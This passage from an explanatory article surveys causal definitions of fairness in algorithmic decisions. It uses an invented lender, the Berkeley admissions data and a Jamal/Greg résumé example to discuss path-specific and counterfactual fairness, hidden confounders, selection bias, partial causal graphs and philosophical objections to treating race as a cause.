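The rows of the next table differ only in which paths are judged unacceptable, while the lender's formula, files and graph stay the same. The third column gives the refused applicant's score after changing her group along the unacceptable paths, assuming she would then have lived outside the listed districts.

| Unacceptable paths | Gap that counts against the lender | Applicant's score | Decision |
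|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39 | Refused |
| Income | 5 | 44 | Refused |
| District | 12 | 59 | Approved |
| Both | 17 | 64 | Approved |

The applicant has grounds for complaint in the last two rows but not in the first two. More data could make the 12 and the 5 more precise, but it could not change which row applies to the lender.

The works discussed here interpret the arrow from gender to department in the Berkeley graph differently. Kusner and colleagues consider gender's influence on department choice acceptable if the applicant controls that choice. In their version of the example, Plečko and Bareinboim attribute women's lower rate of applying to science departments to social pressure. Accepting this explanation weakens the case for calling department a resolving variable, though someone who accepts it may still think the university should not have to correct for that pressure.

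Labelling whole variables can also be too coarse. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college where race influences applicants' educational opportunities, which in turn influence their test scores. Better opportunities prepare students better for college, which an admissions committee might accept as a reason for a higher score, but they also give access to test coaching, which it might not accept. Both paths run through the same score. To follow only the coaching path, the tester changes a student's opportunities where they feed into the test but keeps the student's preparation the same. Kilbertus and colleagues find judging every path tedious in practice and think that labels on variables cover most cases, but such labels would not cover a test score like this one.

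Data often cannot even show which paths carry the attribute's influence. Plečko and Bareinboim give two hypothetical explanations for the 14-point difference between men's and women's admission rates at Berkeley. In the first, 70 per cent of men and half of women apply to science departments, which admit 80 per cent of applicants. Other departments admit 10 per cent, and gender has no direct effect on admission. In the second, department has no effect, and the university favours men directly, admitting them at a rate 14 points higher than women. The gap alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but admission figures for each department would.

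Complete records are not always enough to detect unresolved discrimination either. Kilbertus and colleagues constructed two sets of equations that produce identical data on an attribute, an outcome, two features and the best possible prediction. In the first, the attribute influences feature X₁, which influences the outcome, and the prediction uses X₁. In the second, the attribute influences the outcome, the outcome influences feature X₂, and the prediction adds the attribute to X₂. In both, X₁ always equals the attribute plus X₂, so the predictions are identical. If X₁ is a resolving variable, only the second prediction has unresolved discrimination, but no fairness measure computed from the data alone can distinguish the two cases. Such an exact match needs finely tuned equations, though they argue that it can arise naturally when people design predictors.

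### From measurement to rule

A developer might go further and require that the protected attribute have no influence on a model's decisions along the unacceptable paths. Nilforoshan and colleagues examined how such requirements affect decisions by imagining a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. They considered everyone who wants more graduates and gives diversity some weight or none. These people agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each racial group, and disagree only about how much diversity matters.

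The first theorem covers several causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness. For almost every possible population, all these people would consider any admissions policy that satisfies one of these definitions worse than some other policy available to the college. The theorem requires only that the applicants' estimated value to the college vary smoothly, without large clusters at a single value, and, for path-specific fairness, that the features on which the definition compares people take finitely many values. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could replace each definition's policy with one that yielded both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

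Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy in the simulation was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission. A second theorem explains why. Suppose the college sees only race and test score, and the highest chance of admission for any applicant is 60 per cent. If the applicants with that chance had belonged to the other group, their scores would have covered every possible value. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance in that case to be 60 per cent too. Since nobody has a better chance than that, everyone in the other group must have exactly a 60 per cent chance, whatever their score. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group does too.

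Suppose the college also records age, and race has no influence on age. The same argument then applies separately at each age. Applicants of the same age must all have the same chance of admission, so the college has to ignore the test and decide on age alone, which nobody trying to protect applicants from racial bias would choose to do.

The second theorem requires stronger conditions than the first. The requirement must hold for every combination of recorded features, and a change of group must be able to turn any score into any other. If a change of group moved every score by the same amount, the college could still admit by score, with a different cut-off for each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. The law-school model built from residuals assumes one, since its equations shift every student's marks by a fixed amount for race and sex. So does the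 invented lender example, where the income equation has a constant difference of 10. Under the equations used for the refused applicant, a counterfactually fair lender could rank people by income after adjusting for group, but could not use the district. If the effect on income varied so much that any income could become any other, the lender would have to approve loans by lottery.

One possible defense of counterfactual fairness is that Kusner and colleagues allow predictions based on hidden causes, such as a student's knowledge, and treat these causes as if they had been measured. Knowledge stays the same when race changes, so a prediction based on it does too. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider decisions based on recorded features. Their version seems closer to practice, because a college has to estimate knowledge from marks, and different marks would have led to a different estimate.

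Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a result similar to the first theorem for equalised odds, an ordinary statistical rule that requires a model to have the same error rates in each group. Their objection therefore applies to exact fairness constraints more widely, not just causal ones. It also depends on the preferences they consider. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect a decision through biased tests might accept having fewer students graduate to prevent it, and the theorem does not show that this person is mistaken.

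In 2017, Kusner and colleagues had already conceded that banks may find it unfair to have to lend at rates that do not match borrowers' chances of success. They answered that fair lending could increase the number of successful businesses owned by women and so gradually weaken the prejudice that lowers women's chances of success. Nilforoshan and colleagues take the population as fixed, so their result does not rule this out, but Kusner and colleagues offer no measurements to show that it happens.

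These results are much less damaging to causal measures used as diagnostics. The theorems concern the best policy available when an influence must be exactly zero. A tester who reports that 12 points of the lender's gap come through district and 5 through income has not required either number to be zero. The lender can then check whether district predicts repayment for a good reason, and compare what would be lost by removing it with the harm it does. But if a developer blocks every model whose interval excludes zero, then with enough data even a trivial effect would get a model blocked, and the developer would be enforcing the kind of constraint that led the college to admit students by age.

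## The assumptions a causal-graph result depends on

The estimates that 12 points of the gap come through district and that the refused applicant would have scored 59 on average in the other group depend on a graph and its equations as well as the lender's files. The tester assumed that the arrows are correct, that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones, that the files represent the right people, and that a person's noise would be the same in the other group. Data can rule out many graphs and sometimes show that the files are unrepresentative, but they rarely reveal a hidden common cause and cannot show what one person's noise would have been in the other group.

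### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause, or unmeasured confounder, makes two variables correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose that within each group, the lender's applicants from listed districts earn 5 less on average than applicants from elsewhere. Living there may lower people's incomes, or people from poorer families may be more likely both to live there and to earn less. In the second case, moving would not change anyone's income.

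If living in a district lowers income, 13.5 points of the 17-point gap between the groups' mean scores come through district and 3.5 through income alone. If family wealth explains the income difference between districts, 12 points come through district and 5 through income. Both cases could produce identical records of group, district and income, so the tester needs data on family wealth or an estimate of how much a hidden cause could change the split.

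Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to make such an estimate. They used the law-school example, in which race may influence both college grades and the entrance test score, and grades may influence the test score. A hidden cause of both marks would make their noise terms correlated. The method has five steps:

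1. Fit the equations assuming no such correlation, and calculate each student's noise terms.
2. Train a predictor on the noise terms alone. If the assumption is right, the predictor is counterfactually fair.
3. Fit the equations again with the correlation between the noise terms fixed at some value p.
4. Use these new equations to calculate the marks each student would have had in another racial group, and give those marks to the predictor from step 2.
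5. Average the squared difference between each student's two predictions. This is the predictor's unfairness if p is the true correlation.

The tester cannot estimate p, the correlation between the two features' noise, from the data, so they try a range of values. Alternatively, the tester can decide how much unfairness would be too much, find the smallest correlation that would cause it, and ask experts whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. With more than two features, the method searches for the set of correlations below a chosen limit that would cause the most unfairness. It cannot set them all to the limit, because some combinations are impossible. For example, if one feature's noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated with each other.

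On the law-school data, unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, levelled off between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The curve had a similar shape for a 2014 survey of UK National Health Service staff, where the task was to predict health from three measures of job satisfaction. In both cases, the predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary models, one trained with race and one without it.

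The comparison with ordinary models is weaker than it looks, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured those models' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's for the same people, not by how much they changed when race changed. The researchers also suspect that the first rise in the law-school curve comes from a slight misfit in the model and the last from numerical problems, so the curve may reflect more than the effect of confounding. They considered only hidden causes that link one feature to another, which leaves out cases where a hidden cause links the protected attribute itself to a feature, as when parents pass on both group and neighbourhood.

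### Selection into the data

Causal fairness models usually treat the protected attribute as if it had been assigned at random. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) show that this follows from two common assumptions, that the noise terms are independent and that the attribute shares no causes with other variables. Under these assumptions, for example, if the men who applied to law school had been born female, their marks would on average have matched those of the women who applied. Statisticians call this property ignorability, and randomised trials are designed to achieve it.

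This assumption is hard to believe for law-school applicants. It implies that every man who applied would also have gone to college and taken the entrance test had he been born female. In the 1950s, that would almost certainly have been false for most of the men. Birth sex is close to random in the whole population, but it may not be random among applicants, because sex and marks both affect who applies.

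Selection could cause the same problem for the invented lender. Suppose people with A = 1 earn 30 on average across the city, but mostly the better-off ones apply for loans, so applicants with A = 1 average 40. Everyone with A = 0 applies, and they average 50. The refused applicant earns 38, which is 2 below the average for applicants in her group but 8 above the average for the whole group. If that noise of 8 carried over to the other group, she would earn 58 there instead of 48, and outside the listed districts she would score 69 instead of 64.

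Fawkes and colleagues prove that the usual kind of causal model can give the right counterfactuals only if ignorability holds among the people selected into the data. A tester could justify such a model by arguing that the data cover everyone or that selection was random. The only other argument is that the influences on selection happen to cancel exactly, which is hard to defend.

Data can sometimes show that ignorability fails. Women entered the Adult income dataset at about 0.475 times the rate of men. If ignorability held, a woman's chance of selection would be 0.475 times the chance she would have had as a man with the corresponding features, so it could not exceed 0.475. But Adult includes everyone in the underlying census data who meets a few rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who meets the rules is certain to be selected, so no model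 of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals for sex in Adult. A dataset that passes this check may still violate ignorability.

The researchers left race out of this argument because they did not think it resembled a random assignment, even in the whole population. A child's race is already associated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood.

They also describe a law-school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. Someone who reaches the application stage despite this is probably exceptional, but the usual model would treat them as an average applicant without the disability. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can rate this applicant at least as highly as one with the same marks and no disability. Both points can be true, as the lender example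 shows. The usual adjustment raises the refused applicant's income from 38 to 48, which puts her ahead of an applicant with A = 0 who earns 38, but if selection worked as described above, the adjustment is still 10 too small.

### A graph that is only partly known

Data can narrow down the possible arrows. In the original lending example, income and district are unrelated among people of the same group, so the tester can normally rule out an arrow between them. If there are no hidden causes, three graphs remain: N ← A → I, N → A → I, and I → A → N. All three imply this same pattern of independence, so the tester can't choose among them by collecting more files without further assumptions about the equations.

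Zuo, Wei and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, present an algorithm that sorts features by whether the protected attribute influences them in every remaining graph, in some of them, or in none. A predictor that uses only features from the last group is counterfactually fair whichever graph is true. The lender has no such features, because A influences income in two of the three graphs and district in two.

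If the tester also knows that no other variable influences the protected attribute, the algorithm can determine for every feature whether the attribute influences it, even when some other arrows remain unclear. For the lender, only the graph N ← A → I remains, so both features are effects of A. This conclusion still assumes there are no hidden causes, such as parents who pass on both group and neighbourhood.

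Zuo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 10 variables and 20 arrows.

| Features used | Unfairness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except the protected attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Those it may not influence | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Those it certainly does not influence | 0 | 1.137 |
| Those it does not influence in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from excluding everything the attribute influences. Not knowing all the arrows raised the error only from 1.065 to 1.137. But the researchers derived the partial graph from the true one, so the experiment did not test whether an algorithm could learn the partial graph.

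One study learned a causal graph from the records of 395 students to predict their mathematics grades. It assumed that nothing influenced sex. In the resulting graph, sex influenced only study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Restricting the model to features that sex did not influence raised its typical error from 3.49 to 3.51. The model's measured unfairness was zero, but that measurement relied on the learned graph, so it could not reveal a mistake in the graph.

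Zuo and colleagues reported in 2022 that algorithms could recover partial graphs accurately from large simulated datasets. But they assumed that there was no selection bias and no hidden causes, because the algorithms do not work well with either, and data about people often have both. Learned graphs can also contain obvious errors. In Du and Chen's 2025 graph of the Adult dataset, for example, marital status influences gender. It is safer to use a learned graph as a list of arrows for experts to check.

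### Why the right graph is not enough for one person

Even with the right graph and perfect data, the tester can't be certain what score the refused applicant would have had in the other group. The files show that 80 per cent of people with A = 1 and 20 per cent of people with A = 0 live in listed districts, but not whether the same person would live in one under both values of A. The next table gives three possibilities that fit the files equally well.

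| Would live in a listed district | Maximum overlap | Independent | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In either group | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| Only with A = 1 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| Only with A = 0 | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| In neither group | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| Refused applicant's chance of still living there | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Her expected score | 59 | 60 | 64 |

The first column matches the earlier equation, which gave the refused applicant a one in four chance of still living in a listed district and scoring 44 instead of 64. With less overlap, that chance falls and her expected score rises. Even an experiment that could randomly assign people to groups would reveal only the 80 and 20 per cent figures, not the overlap.

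A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions determine a range for it but not a single value. The range can still be useful, because the tester can report it without choosing between the columns. Under either column, the applicant would have at least a 75 per cent chance of approval in the other group, compared with no chance in her own.

The range also depends on her income noise staying the same, which a tester cannot confirm from the files either. Suppose the incomes a person would have in the two groups both follow the bell curve used earlier, with correlation ρ. An applicant with A = 1 who earns 60 is 20 above her group's average, so her expected income in the other group is 50 + 20ρ. That is 70 if ρ is 1, as in the lending equations, and 50 if the two incomes are unrelated. The value of ρ matters less for the refused applicant, who is close to her group's average.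 A tester may reasonably think that someone who does well in one group would also do well in the other, but the files contain no evidence of how strong the link is.

Comparing whole groups avoids this problem. If the other assumptions hold, the 17-point gap and its split into 12 and 5 depend only on how income and district are distributed with A = 1 and with A = 0.

### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

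Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, which a tester can check without a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this requirement is nearly equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

Counterfactual fairness leads to demographic parity if the noise has the same distribution in every group. A counterfactually fair prediction does not change with the group, so it depends only on the noise, and the predictions then also have the same distribution in every group.

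The proof of the converse starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and builds a causal model around it. It treats each person's prediction as a hidden trait, u. Because the predictions have the same distribution in every group, u is independent of group membership, as these models require of hidden causes. A predictor that returns u gives a person the same result whichever group they belong to, so it is counterfactually fair in this model.

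Silva objects that calling a calculated number a hidden cause does not make it one. His counterexample subtracts the group average from a feature and divides by the group's standard deviation. The lender's adjusted score, 40 + 0.5(I + 10A), also removes the difference between the group averages. It has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies parity. The applicant with A = 1 who earns 60 scores 75. If her noise stayed the same in the other group, she would earn 70 and again score 75. If her incomes in the two groups were unrelated, she would score 65 on average in the other group. The adjusted score satisfies parity in both cases but is counterfactually fair only in the first.

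Which side of the dispute is right depends on whether the tester may choose the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a setting where nobody has specified a causal model and they can build their own. The theorem holds in that setting, but it offers applicants little protection, because a lender could describe any score that satisfies parity as counterfactually fair. If the model has to describe the real world, parity is not enough for counterfactual fairness without strong assumptions, such as noise that carries over unchanged.

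Inferring parity from counterfactual fairness is safer, and Silva accepts the inference for the basic definition when group membership is independent of the noise. But it can fail when the data are a selected sample. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the whole population, if ignorability fails in the selected data, at least one truly counterfactually fair predictor violates parity there. The inference also fails for path-specific fairness. If the path through income is considered acceptable, a lender that scores people on income alone satisfies path-specific fairness, even though the groups' mean scores still differ by 5 points.

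Rosenblatt and Witter also ran experiments in which two simple methods for achieving parity beat three methods from Kusner and colleagues on fairness, accuracy and speed. But Rosenblatt and Witter's version of one of those three only deleted the protected attribute, whereas the original also excludes every feature the attribute influences, so that comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

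### When a group metric can stand in for a counterfactual test

Parity is one of several group metrics, and the right one to check depends on why the protected attribute and the label are associated. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, match three causes to three metrics:

- **Mismeasured labels.** Police may be more likely to record crimes by members of one group. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to demographic parity.
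- **Selection on the label.** A medical dataset may include only people who had laboratory tests, which are more common among the sick and the well-off. The matching metric is equalised odds.
- **Selection on the features.** A bank may have data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and their group. The matching metric is calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of the outcome in each group.

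They tested this on the Adult dataset with an invented protected attribute. They introduced each kind of bias, trained a counterfactually fair predictor and measured the gap between groups on all three metrics.

| Bias introduced | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured labels | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
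| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the matching metric was close to zero. A tester who chose the wrong one would have rejected a fair predictor.

The conditions that Veitch and colleagues derived for counterfactual invariance also depend on the causal graph. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes signs on a scan, a tester checking whether a model relies on the type of scanner should compare its predictions across scanners among patients with the same diagnosis.

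The match between counterfactual fairness and group metrics depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the protected attribute does not affect the true outcome and that, within each group, only features unaffected by the attribute help predict the label. The invented lender probably violates this, because group affects income and income may affect repayment. The second, called faithfulness, is that influences do not cancel each other exactly.

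Faithfulness is especially doubtful if the developer trained the model to satisfy the metric. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing group-fairness tools to achieve counterfactual fairness. But a model can achieve parity by balancing a feature that favours one group against one that favours the other. Training for parity rewards this, so passing the test is weak evidence that individuals would receive the same prediction if they belonged to the other group.

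A failed test depends on fewer assumptions. If group membership is independent of the noise among the lender's applicants, the mean scores of 61 and 44 are enough to show that the model is not counterfactually fair.

### Testing a causal claim without knowing every mechanism

A tester can sometimes refute a causal claim without knowing the hidden causes or their strength. The Berkeley admissions data illustrate such a test and how little it may reveal. In 1973, the university admitted about 44 per cent of 8,442 male applicants and 35 per cent of 4,321 female applicants. The statistician William Kruskal objected to explaining this gap by women's choice of departments, because a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both that choice and the admission decision.

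Comparing men and women within departments can be misleading. Suppose women apply to a certain department only if they are exceptionally well prepared, while men apply with ordinary preparation. If the department admits both at the same rate, it may be biased against women.

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, tested the claim that sex has no direct effect on admission while allowing for any such factor. If the claim is true, whether department d would admit a particular person does not depend on that person's sex. The share of people it would admit must be at least as large as the share of all men who applied there and got in. The share it would reject must be at least as large as the share of all women who applied there and did not get in. Nobody can be in both groups, so

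P(D = d, admitted | man) + P(D = d, rejected | woman) ≤ 1.

The same must hold with the sexes swapped. The argument depends on hidden traits having the same distribution among male and female applicants, but selection could make the distributions differ.

In a hypothetical university, 90 per cent of each sex apply to one department, which admits 80 per cent of its male applicants and 20 per cent of its female applicants. The share of men who apply and are admitted is 0.72, and so is the share of women who apply and are rejected. If sex affected admission only through choice of department, these shares could add up to at most 1, even if a hidden factor independent of sex influenced both department choice and admission. They add up to 1.44, so sex must have a direct effect on admission. The tester does not need to know how the department made its decisions.

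The researchers also prove that whenever the data satisfy these inequalities, some causal model without a direct effect reproduces the data exactly. In those cases, no test that uses only sex, department and admission can refute the claim that sex has no direct effect on admission.

Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to admissions at Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none violated the inequalities. They therefore call the fairness of the admissions undecidable, since models with and without a direct effect both fit the data.

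The test could not have found discrimination in these data. Every sum was below 0.4. For each department, the two sums add up to the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did, which was below 0.8. Neither sum could therefore have exceeded 1, even if the department had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The data are compatible with a direct effect of 60 percentage points in either direction in every department.

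The researchers also analysed data on 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, where 6.57 per cent of men and 3.68 per cent of women graduated with distinction. Unlike at Berkeley, the gap remained when they compared students in the same field. This is evidence of unfairness if no hidden factor affects both field and distinction. When the researchers allowed for such a factor, the data again could not settle whether the process was unfair.

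The invented lender could not use this test to find out whether its former loan officers had used group membership directly. Listed districts contain 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. These shares add up to exactly 1, so no pattern of approvals could violate the inequality. The tester would need records of what else the officers knew about each applicant.

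## Whether race or sex can be the cause that a test varies

To find out how the refused applicant would have fared in the other group, the tester set A to 0 and followed the change through the graph, as if group membership were a switch. The statistician Paul Holland objected in 1986 that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same person. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, considers this a practical obstacle that testers can get around, for example by changing the name on a résumé. Kohler-Hausmann's own objection is about what race is, and it applies to the résumé test too:

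1. A person suffers racial discrimination only if their race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause only if someone could change it and leave everything else as it was.
3. Race consists partly of the very features that a test leaves as they were.
4. A test that claims to change only race therefore does not measure racial discrimination.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument, using the example of the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. Suppose a language model scores a résumé that has both. A tester makes three more versions, one with the name changed to Greg, one with Howard replaced by a mostly white university of similar standing, and one with both changes. The scores here are invented.

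| Name | Howard | Mostly white university |
|---|---|---|
| Jamal | 70 | 76 |
| Greg | 70 | 76 |

An ordinary name test would compare Jamal's 70 with Greg's 70 and find no effect. How to interpret this result depends on which premise of the argument one rejects.

### Features that make up a category

Kohler-Hausmann starts from social constructivism, which holds that racial categories were produced by history rather than biology. Slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregated housing turned certain physical features into marks of social position. On this view, a name or skin colour is a sign of race, and changing the sign doesn't change the social position it signals. The sign also affects how people interpret everything else about a person, so two applicants of different races cannot be identical in every other way.

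*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies this to causal graphs. Such graphs assume modularity, meaning each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that someone could in principle change without disturbing the others. The assumption fails when one thing is part of another instead of an effect of it. For example, going to Sunday Mass is part of what it is to be Catholic. An arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" would let an analyst suppose that every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, and that being Catholic still meant the same thing and had the same other effects.

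They make the same criticism of the Berkeley admissions graph. To isolate the direct effect of sex, an analyst might ask how the university would treat women if they applied to maths as often as men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of maths with men is part of what sex means in our society. Without that association, being a woman would mean something different, so the answer is of little help in judging whether the actual admissions process discriminates. They propose diagramming what makes up a category as a basis for debating which ways of treating its members are wrong, but give no procedure for turning such a diagram into a test.

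They also concede that a researcher could easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects the Pope's infallibility, and record the decision. But they dispute that the result isolates the effect of being Catholic. Similarly, a tester can put the name Greg and a Howard degree on the same résumé, but the degree may suggest something different about Greg than about Jamal. By this reasoning, the two scores of 70 show that the model treats these two résumés alike, but no list of edits would isolate race. Whether equal scores are fair depends on what the two applicants are owed.

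Kohler-Hausmann therefore rejects the definition of discrimination as worse treatment caused by race. The word "discrimination", like "cruelty", both describes an act and condemns it, so a causal measurement cannot establish discrimination without a moral argument.

The objection matters more for some of the invented lender's arrows than for others. A tester can safely change N, because the formula penalises a listed district whatever the address means to anyone. The arrow from A to N is more doubtful. If living in a segregated district is part of what belonging to the group means, the district is not a separate effect of membership, and the 12 points that come through it are partly an effect of membership itself.

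### A second Nora

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) extends the objection to both counterfactual fairness and explanations of automated decisions. A lender might tell a refused applicant, Nora, that she would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000 instead of $40,000. It is much less clear what it would mean for her to have got the loan if she were not Latina, because this requires a second Nora who differs only in race.

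They consider three theories of race. If race is biological, a variable can represent it, but they regard that theory as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to vary. If race is a social position, they doubt that an analyst can vary it separately from the rest of a person's life. Counterfactual fairness therefore seems to depend on the biological theory.

That conclusion is too quick, because several replies to the objection accept that race is social and still make sense of such counterfactuals. Kasirzadeh and Smart's other point is harder to answer: whether the claim about Nora is true depends on which imagined worlds count as similar to the real one, and people can reasonably disagree about that. In the lending example, the refused applicant's score in the other group depends on whether she keeps her address. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask developers to state which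 theory of race they have adopted and why, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed, and whether the answer changes under another method.

### Changing what the reader perceives

In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed that the cause in such studies is the decision-maker's perception of race, not race itself. An employer's perception of an applicant's race can change while the applicant's race stays the same. This approach suits résumé tests, where the employer knows only what is on the page.

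On this view, a fair comparison changes whatever is needed to change the perceived race. Replacing Jamal with Greg may not be enough. If the model takes any Howard graduate to be Black, both versions convey the same race, and the equal scores are no evidence of whether perceived race affects the score. The tester could use the mostly white university in both versions and check that the model infers different races from the names. If it does, the scores of 76 and 76 suggest that perceived race did not affect this decision.

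Perception cannot replace race everywhere in a causal graph, though. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that an employer's perception of a candidate does not affect how the candidate got their qualifications. If race influenced Jamal's choice of university, it did so before this employer saw his résumé.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer the perception view by asking what people perceive. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people two versions of a woman moving her lips and waving a stick, one with a pointed hat and warts and one without. If the hat and warts only tell viewers which category the woman belongs to, her action is the same in both versions. But viewers may see a witch casting a spell in one and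 an ordinary woman talking to herself in the other, in which case the action also differs, although her movements are identical.

Studies of race perception usually define the effect as the average of

Y(b, x) − Y(w, x),

where Y is the decision, b and w are the perceptions that someone is Black or White, and x is everything else in the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that x does not really stay the same, because readers interpret it in the light of race. They cite a 1996 paper reporting that people see a push as violent when the person pushing is Black, but are less likely to when he is White. A researcher who holds x fixed may therefore be removing part of what it is to perceive race. That can be justified, but the justification has to be a moral view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment.

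Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is a null result from Gaebler and colleagues (2022), who found that prosecutors charged Black and White arrestees at similar rates when the arrest charges, the number of earlier arrests and other recorded facts were the same. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the same number of earlier arrests can mean different things. Because Black people face a higher risk of arrest, a clean record is more surprising for a Black arrestee than for a White one. Equal charging rates are therefore evidence of fairness only if equal records should lead to equal treatment. By the same reasoning, a higher charging rate for White arrestees with the same record would not by itself show discrimination against them.

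A tester can partly check whether a name changes how a language model treats a degree by running all four combinations of name and university. In the invented scores, Howard lowers the score by 6 points under either name, so there is no sign that the name changes the degree's effect. If Howard had lowered Jamal's score by 6 points and left Greg's unchanged, a name test that used only the mostly white university would have missed the difference.

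### Changing one component or one signal

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow accept that nobody can change race as a whole. In 2016 they described it as a "bundle of sticks", with components that researchers can study separately. On this view, a tester measures the effect of one component at a time. For example, the tester could change the name in one comparison and the university in another, and might find that the name has no effect but the university changes the score by 6 points. The result for the name would not show whether the other components have an effect.

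Weinberger objects that this does not explain why experimenters choose the names they do. Changing Greg to Todd also changes the name, but nobody would call that a test of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names for their study of employers using birth records and a survey of how people perceived the names. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names but were not perceived as such. A name was useful to them only if employers could reliably infer race from it.

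Kohler-Hausmann worries instead that changing one component could alter the whole bundle. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with a study that sends employers in one city so many résumés with the name Jamal that they come to see the name differently. This is unlikely to be a problem when a tester runs a finished model privately, because the test doesn't retrain the model or change what anyone thinks of the name.

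Weinberger's own reply is that names are signals of race, not parts of it, so a tester can vary the name without varying race. Similarly, nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can label an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. The difference shows the effect of authenticity, even though the painting's authenticity has not changed. Authenticity matters only because of how a society values art, so a category can be socially constructed and still be distinct from the signals people use to detect it.

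For the résumé, this means changing every signal that reveals the applicant's race. A degree from Howard is such a signal, but it is also a qualification. Weinberger accepts that deciding which routes from race to the decision count as discrimination requires a moral assumption. If the tester assumes that an employer may consider the university, only the name is left to test. A null result is then evidence against discrimination in this decision only if the reader could not tell the applicant's race from the degree. If the university should not count, the tester changes both the university and the name and finds a difference of 6 points.

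The method works less well when the list of signals has no clear end. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics had actors perform it with the candidates' genders swapped. Many people in the audience reacted more negatively to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original. But people judge a smile or a gesture differently in a man and a woman, so this does not show that gender had made no difference. The actors could have changed the smiles and gestures too, but then it is hard to say what they should have kept. Weinberger concludes that causal tests make sense for some questions about race and gender but not for all.

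Mossé and colleagues object that to escape the argument completely, Weinberger would have to treat universities, social class and everything else a test might hold fixed as mere signals of race. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, the narrow view that critics of causal tests reject. The objection seems stronger for Howard University than for the name, because attending a historically Black university can be part of living as a Black person as well as a sign of it.

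### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues accept that race is partly made up of such features, but argue that it can still be a cause. Suppose someone has trained a bird to peck at red objects. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, for example from crimson to cyan, yet it still makes sense to say that the bird pecks because the object is red. "Red" and "crimson" describe the same fact at different levels of detail. Modularity is a reasonable requirement for variables at the same level, but not between a colour and its shades. In the same way, race can be a higher-level description of a person's ancestry, appearance, name, education and social position.

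The higher-level description is useful only if it is causally consistent, meaning that every way of changing red to blue has the same effect on the bird. Mossé and colleagues accept approximate consistency for race, but the invented scores are not even approximately consistent. Changing Jamal to Greg and changing Howard to a mostly White university both make it more likely that the applicant is White, yet the first adds nothing to the score and the second adds 6 points. Race therefore has no single effect on the score unless someone decides how to combine the two effects.

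This is the best reply to the formal argument, because something can be a cause even if nobody can change it without changing its parts. But whether race has a stable enough effect to be a useful cause is then largely an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

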